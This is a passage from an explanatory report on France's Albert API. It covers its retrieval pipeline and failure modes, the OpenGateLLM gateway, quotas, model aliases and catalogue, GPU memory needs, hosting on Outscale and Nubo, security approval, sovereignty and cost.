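3. The reranker scores each of the 50 against the question. The passage on fees for lost cards rises to the top, and the passports drop down the list.
4. The application keeps the best five. It numbers them and adds their titles and addresses.
5. A language model receives the question, the five passages and an instruction to answer only from them and to cite their numbers.
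6. The application replaces the numbers with links. The adviser reads that the resident has to pay, opens the fiche and checks the amount.

DINUM's Ragtime toolkit provides most of these steps as ready-made packages. One package formats the retrieved chunks with their citations for the model. Guillaume Tell had to be trained on thousands of examples to cite passages, but current models can usually do it when prompted.

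### Where the answer can go wrong

The fiche may be out of date. On the Friday schedule, a fee that changes on a Saturday would stay wrong in the database for almost a week. The labour ministry pages pass through one more copy, because MEDIATECH downloads them from a code repository rather than from the ministry's site. An application that downloaded the dataset in spring and never updated it would be even further out of date. Its answers would look as reliable as current ones, because they would link to the current page but use text from the old one. Displaying the date stored with each chunk would at least warn the adviser.

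A cut can also separate a rule from its condition. If one chunk ends with "replacement is free" and the next begins with "provided that you hand in the old card", the search may return only the first. The model would then tell someone who has lost the card that a new one is free, and cite a genuine official page. Fetching the neighbouring chunks is a better remedy than the headings in front of each chunk, which are the same for both halves, and it adds only a few hundred tokens.

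Sometimes the search returns the wrong passage. The rules for adults and children, or for passports and identity cards, often use nearly the same sentences. MEDIATECH also makes passages from the same page more alike by putting the page's title and introduction in front of every chunk. Reranking helps only if the right passage is among the candidates, which is a good reason to start with 50 candidates rather than 10.

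Finally, the model can misread the right passage, for example by giving the general rule and leaving out the exception. Bouvard and colleagues measured modest faithfulness scores even with retrieval, which suggests that this is a considerable problem, although some of those errors came from the search.

A developer needs to test the search separately, using real questions with the correct passages marked, because testing only the final answers would not show which of these faults to repair. DINUM's guide to building such assistants, in numerique.gouv.fr's *Guides*, has chapters on reference datasets, evaluation by subject specialists, and why quality declines after launch.

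### The versions before MEDIATECH

Etalab's early retrieval system was much simpler. AgentPublic's *sp-embeddings* repository on Hugging Face contains a folder for Chroma, an open-source database for embeddings, and another for multilingual E5, an embedding model from Microsoft researchers. The main database file is listed at 1.13 gigabytes. The initials "sp" suggest that the database covered service-public.fr.

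This one folder was convenient for a prototype because a developer could download it and start searching. But AgentPublic uploaded it once, with no later updates in its history, so its contents became more outdated each time the rules changed. E5 also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, a sixteenth of bge-m3's limit. MEDIATECH improves on the folder mainly because it can rebuild the collections on a schedule and covers many more sources.

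The software for the France services assistant came between the two. Etalab created the repository for *France services backend* (2024) in February 2024 and was still changing it in mid-October. By then the assistant was becoming one of several applications on a shared service, and the repository's introduction described the software as a web application within the Albert project and referred readers to Albert API for everything else.

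### The France services trial

In December 2023, the government announced on numerique.gouv.fr that the trial would take place in "the coming months". Its plan to start with volunteers was reasonable, but volunteers tend to be more enthusiastic and more comfortable with computers than their colleagues, so their satisfaction would not reliably predict how a national rollout would go. A stronger trial would have advisers answer the same questions with and without Albert, and have specialists mark the answers.

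Prime Minister Gabriel Attal was less cautious in an April 2024 speech published on info.gouv.fr. He announced a sovereign French AI that now served the French people and would "revolutionise" public services. He credited an engineer named Ulrich with writing the first lines of code in June 2023, and eight colleagues with helping to create Albert. A team of nine could build a retrieval assistant in that time, but showing that it was reliable across some 3,000 fiches would be a much larger task.

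Neither the assistant's entry in DINUM's annual report for 2024 nor its code repository shows how many advisers used the assistant, how often its answers were correct, or whether DINUM extended or stopped the trial.

DILA's experience gives some idea of the difficulty. In February 2025 Duclos-Grisier told the inquiry that DILA was building its own RAG tool, which drew only on the service-public.fr fiches. Although DILA knew these texts well, too few of the answers were relevant for the tool to work without human intervention, so DILA used it only internally. Duclos-Grisier did not say what percentage were relevant. DILA also kept the tool from the public because of its cost and environmental impact.

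Members of the Assemblée nationale heard no comparable figures for Albert at that hearing, and the two tools may have differed in quality. Albert's task at the counter was also easier, because a trained adviser could catch a bad answer before it reached the resident. This safeguard works only if the adviser has time to open the source while the resident waits.

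## The models Albert API serves and the servers they run on

Albert API's search tools only find passages. The answer comes from a language model that DINUM hosts but did not train, and applications reach it through gateway software called OpenGateLLM. In July 2025, DINUM still called this software Albert API. Other organisations can run their own copies of the software under the MIT licence. *etalab-ia/OpenGateLLM*, an entry in code.gouv.fr, the state's catalogue of public code, lists the last change to the code as 31 March 2026.

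### How the gateway handles a request

State employees can apply for access online and receive their login details within 24 hours, according to DINUM's developer guide, *Introduction*, as of August 2026. The developer gets a key, which the application sends with every request. OpenGateLLM checks the key and the account's limits, looks up the model, forwards the request to a server running that model, and returns the answer in OpenAI's format.

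That server probably runs vLLM, a program that loads a model onto graphics cards and generates answers for many users at once. OpenGateLLM supports vLLM, and Etalab used it in earlier deployment code, listed on code.gouv.fr as *etalab-ia / albert-models*.

Several servers can run copies of the same model. By default, the gateway picks one at random, though the operator can set it to choose the least busy, according to OpenGateLLM's *Configuration*, technical documentation from November 2025. If a request fails, the gateway retries up to three times, three seconds apart. DINUM may have changed these settings.

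The operator has to make sure the copies are the same, or the quality of answers will vary from one request to the next. For embedding models, OpenGateLLM checks only that all copies produce lists of the same length, so it would not detect two different models that each produce 1,024 numbers.

### Quotas

DINUM limits both requests and tokens. It sets the limits separately for each model, so an application that has used up its allowance for one can still call another. These were the quotas for two of the main models in Albert API's catalogue on 20 October 2026:

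| Model and type of access | Requests per minute | Requests per day | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, experimentation | 10 | 1,000 | 128,000 | 1,280,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b, limited production | 50 | 5,000 | 246,000 | Unlimited |
| Mistral Small 3.2, experimentation | 50 | 1,000 | 128,000 | 2,460,000 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, limited production | 100 | 50,000 | 246,000 | Unlimited |

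If an application uses 3,000 tokens per question, including the retrieved passages and the answer, experimental access to gpt-oss-120b would allow about 430 questions a day. It would reach the daily token limit well before the limit of 1,000 requests. That number of questions is enough for a prototype, while production access would let 1,000 civil servants each ask five questions a day.

OpenGateLLM can also set a price per million tokens for each model and deduct the cost of use from a user's budget. How this works in practice depends on the account's terms, according to DINUM's *Types de modèles*.

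### Aliases

An alias is another name for a model. In October 2026, "openweight-medium" was an alias for Mistral Small 3.2. If DINUM points the alias at a new model, every application that uses it switches with its next request, without any code changes. DINUM has eight aliases, each starting with "openweight-": small, medium, large, code, embeddings, rerank, OCR and audio.

Some aliases are more misleading. DINUM still accepts "mistral-medium-2508", which appears to refer to a version from August 2025, but now serves Mistral Medium 3.5 under that name. A developer who chose the dated name to keep the model's behaviour fixed therefore gets a different model.

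### The catalogue

The models that DINUM offered in 2024 and 2025 are only partly known. DINUM's *Modèles (liste)*, an undated guide, still gives Mistral and Meta as examples of suppliers. The Meta model was probably a version of Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024, around the time Albert API opened.

By October 2026, the catalogue had no Llama model and none of AgentPublic's fine-tuned models. Besides the two bge models for search, it contained:

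| Model | Developer | Parameters | Licence | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Mistral AI | 8.9B | Apache 2.0 | Simple tasks, such as classifying or correcting text |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral AI | 24B | Apache 2.0 | Moderately complex chat, images |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 30.7B | Apache 2.0 | Moderately complex chat, images (on trial) |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117B (5.1B active) | Apache 2.0 | Complex tasks |
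| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral AI | 128B | Modified MIT | Reasoning, code, images (partner ministries only) |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Alibaba | 30.5B (3.3B active) | Apache 2.0 | Code |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 284B (13B active) | MIT | Code (on trial) |
| LightOnOCR 2 | LightOn | 1B | Apache 2.0 | Text from scanned pages |
| Mistral OCR | Mistral AI | 3B | Proprietary | Text and images from documents (partner ministries only) |
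| Whisper large v3 | OpenAI | 1.55B | Apache 2.0 | Speech transcription |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | Alibaba | 8B | Apache 2.0 | Embeddings of text, images and video (on trial) |

Most of Albert's models are foreign. Counting the bge models, five of the thirteen are French, five are Chinese and three are American.

Mistral Medium 3.5 and Mistral OCR are available only to partner ministries that request them. The catalogue doesn't define "partner", but the term probably refers to ministries that help pay for DINUM's shared AI services. DINUM suggests gpt-oss-120b, an American model, to everyone else as an alternative to Mistral Medium, the largest French model.

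### The replacements planned for autumn 2026

DINUM planned to remove Qwen3-Coder on 31 October and Mistral Small 3.2 on 1 December. The catalogue's calendar lists DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B as their replacements, but the individual entries list both only as candidates that DINUM would assess using user feedback.

Both dates have passed, but it is unclear whether DINUM made either change. Its dates are not always firm. The trial of Qwen3-VL-Embedding was due to end on 1 October, but DINUM still listed the model as on trial on 20 October. If both replacements went ahead, Ministral 3 8B, the smallest chat model, is now the only French one open to every administration.

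Even with an alias, developers need to test the new model. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and DINUM recommends 0.15 for Mistral Small and 1.0 for Gemma. An application that kept Mistral Small's setting would run Gemma well below its recommended temperature. DeepSeek V4 Flash can process 131,072 tokens at once on Albert API, half as many as Qwen3-Coder. It also calls external tools only if the request explicitly sets "tool_choice" to "auto". A coding assistant without that setting could stop editing files after switching to DeepSeek, even though the alias still worked.

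DINUM also warns that DeepSeek's answers may be censored in some ways. It recommends the model only for generating code, not for general conversation, and the trial was partly meant to test whether these limitations were acceptable in a permanent model. Restricting it to code is sensible because programming questions rarely involve politically sensitive subjects. DINUM gives no such warning for Qwen3-Coder, which is also Chinese.

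### How much memory the models need

The 24 billion parameters of Mistral Small 3.2 take up 48 gigabytes at two bytes (16 bits) each. The server also needs memory for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress, and the amount grows with the length of the texts and the number of users. A 48-gigabyte card would therefore be too small, while an 80-gigabyte card would leave about 32 gigabytes for conversations.

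gpt-oss-120b is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion, called *active* parameters, for each token. The server still has to keep all 117 billion in memory because the next token may need different experts. At 16 bits each, they would need 234 gigabytes. OpenAI published most of the parameters at about 4 bits each, which reduces the total to roughly 60 gigabytes and lets the model fit on one 80-gigabyte card.

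The computation per token depends largely on the number of active parameters, so gpt-oss-120b needs only about a fifth as much as Mistral Small, which uses all of its 24 billion parameters for each token. But gpt-oss-120b also generates reasoning before it answers, and DINUM advises developers to allow more than 1,024 tokens even for a short reply. This extra output may be one reason its quotas are tighter than Mistral Small's.

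By the same arithmetic, the planned replacements would need more memory. Gemma 4 31B needs about 61 gigabytes at 16 bits, only 13 more than Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Flash needs 568 gigabytes, against 61 for Qwen3-Coder. Even at 4 bits, its weights alone would take up 142 gigabytes and require at least two 80-gigabyte cards.

### Outscale and Nubo

DINUM rents at least some of the servers that run the models, though its guide calls them "our servers". In the guide, DINUM also promises that the models' makers receive no data from users. In September 2026, DINUM named the host as Outscale, "soon Nubo". Outscale is a private cloud provider and a brand of the French software group Dassault Systèmes. Schaer told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in April 2026 that DINUM used both internal and external graphics cards, but did not give the proportions. The term "state infrastructure" is misleading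 if it suggests that the state owns all the servers.

Nubo would fit that description better. The tax administration, which also developed LLaMandement, runs Nubo as a cloud for other ministries. DINUM gives no date for the move and doesn't say whether Nubo will replace Outscale or be used alongside it. Using both would make the service more resilient, and Schaer told the inquiry that the state would increasingly combine internal and external clouds for this reason.

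### SecNumCloud and security approval

SecNumCloud is a qualification that ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, gives to cloud services that meet its security requirements. The current rules are in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). Version 3.2, from March 2022, added protection against non-European laws, such as American laws that can oblige American companies to hand over data they store in Europe. Dassault Systèmes, which owns Outscale, says in *OUTSCALE, the first Cloud qualified with SecNumCloud 3.2* that Outscale was the first cloud to qualify under this version. By April 2026, seven providers had the qualification. Schaer told the inquiry that the state treats Nubo as equivalent to a qualified service, based on ANSSI's assessment.

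The qualification covers the cloud but not everything that runs on it, so Albert API also needs a security approval (*homologation*), a formal decision that the remaining risks of a particular system are acceptable. A flaw in its software could expose one ministry's documents to another even if the building and servers were secure.

DINUM's statements about this approval conflict. In July 2025, it described Albert API as already approved for secure processing. In September 2026, it was still finalising an approved version for the state's internal data. The earlier approval may have covered less sensitive uses, or DINUM may have announced it too soon. The later statement is more specific and probably more reliable, so a ministry with sensitive files should ask to see the approval decision and check what it covers.

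DINUM also promises that Albert API keeps no trace of conversations and sends no user data over the internet. Keeping these promises depends on how DINUM configures the gateway as well as where the servers are. OpenGateLLM can forward requests to OpenAI's own service, or send web searches to Brave or DuckDuckGo, if the operator turns these features on. By default, it also logs usage in a database, though the log doesn't need to contain the text of conversations. Albert API does have to store the documents that developers upload for search.

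### Foreign models on French servers

This arrangement does well on Schaer's two tests for sovereignty. A request to gpt-oss-120b on Outscale's servers doesn't go to OpenAI, so OpenAI has no copy to hand over to an American court. Schaer also described the sudden loss of cloud services as a serious risk when the state depends on non-European suppliers. OpenAI can't switch this model off, because DINUM can keep running the weights it has already downloaded.

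The case is weaker under the government's broader definition of digital sovereignty. In a circular of 5 February 2026, the Prime Minister defined it as control over dependence on non-European suppliers across the whole chain, including software and hardware. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek chose the training data for their models and how the models should respond to sensitive questions. DINUM can test the results, but it can't inspect all of those choices or reverse them cheaply. For example, it has warned about censorship in DeepSeek, which hosting the model in France doesn't remove.

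DINUM also has no control over future releases. If a foreign company stopped publishing its weights, Albert API would keep the current version, but that version would fall further behind every year. DINUM could switch to another supplier as long as one still published good models. The state also depends on graphics cards, which Schaer included among the dependencies it had only begun to map in April 2026.

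Using only French models would address just some of these concerns. Mistral OCR is French but proprietary, so DINUM depends on Mistral AI to keep using it, whereas it can run gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, without OpenAI. The location of the server and the right to keep running the model probably matter more for confidential files than the developer's nationality. Training choices matter much more when a chatbot explains public policy to citizens.

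### Usage and cost

The most recent usage figures, from DINUM's September 2026 page, average about 1,400 requests a week for each of the roughly 70 projects. That is about 200 a day, which would fit within the experimentation quota. A few large applications may account for most of the traffic, with many of the others barely in use.

DINUM's spending is modest too. It committed 8.7 million euros to AI between 2023 and 2025, or 2.9 million a year, according to the state inspectorates' report *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, April 2026). Over the same period, government departments committed 26.2 million and France Travail, the public employment service, 18.7 million. The DINUM figure covers all its AI work, so the cost of Albert API alone is unknown.

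Schaer told the inquiry that DINUM's AI budget had stayed at its 2023 level while spending on AI rose sharply. Ministries made up some of the difference by helping to fund the shared services. She argued that sharing graphics cards saves money because ministries don't all need them at the same time. If two ministries each need four cards, but at different times of day, they can share four instead of paying for eight.

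Cunéo and colleagues support this approach but found little of it in practice. Ministries were still building separate general-purpose assistants, such as GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG. The inspectors recommended a funded, multi-year plan to pool graphics cards and hosting. Without one, DINUM has to negotiate contributions from the ministries that are paying for their own tools.

### Does the Assistant use Albert API?

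It is unclear which Mistral AI model the Assistant, DINUM's chat tool, uses, or whether its requests pass through Albert API. DINUM presents the two as separate products, one for civil servants and one for developers, but the Assistant could still call Albert API, as Visio and Docs do. Mistral Medium 3.5 would be a natural choice for the Assistant because it is the largest Mistral model in the catalogue. If the Assistant does use Albert API, the figure of 100,000 requests a week is probably outdated, because a chat tool for the whole state could exceed that in a day.
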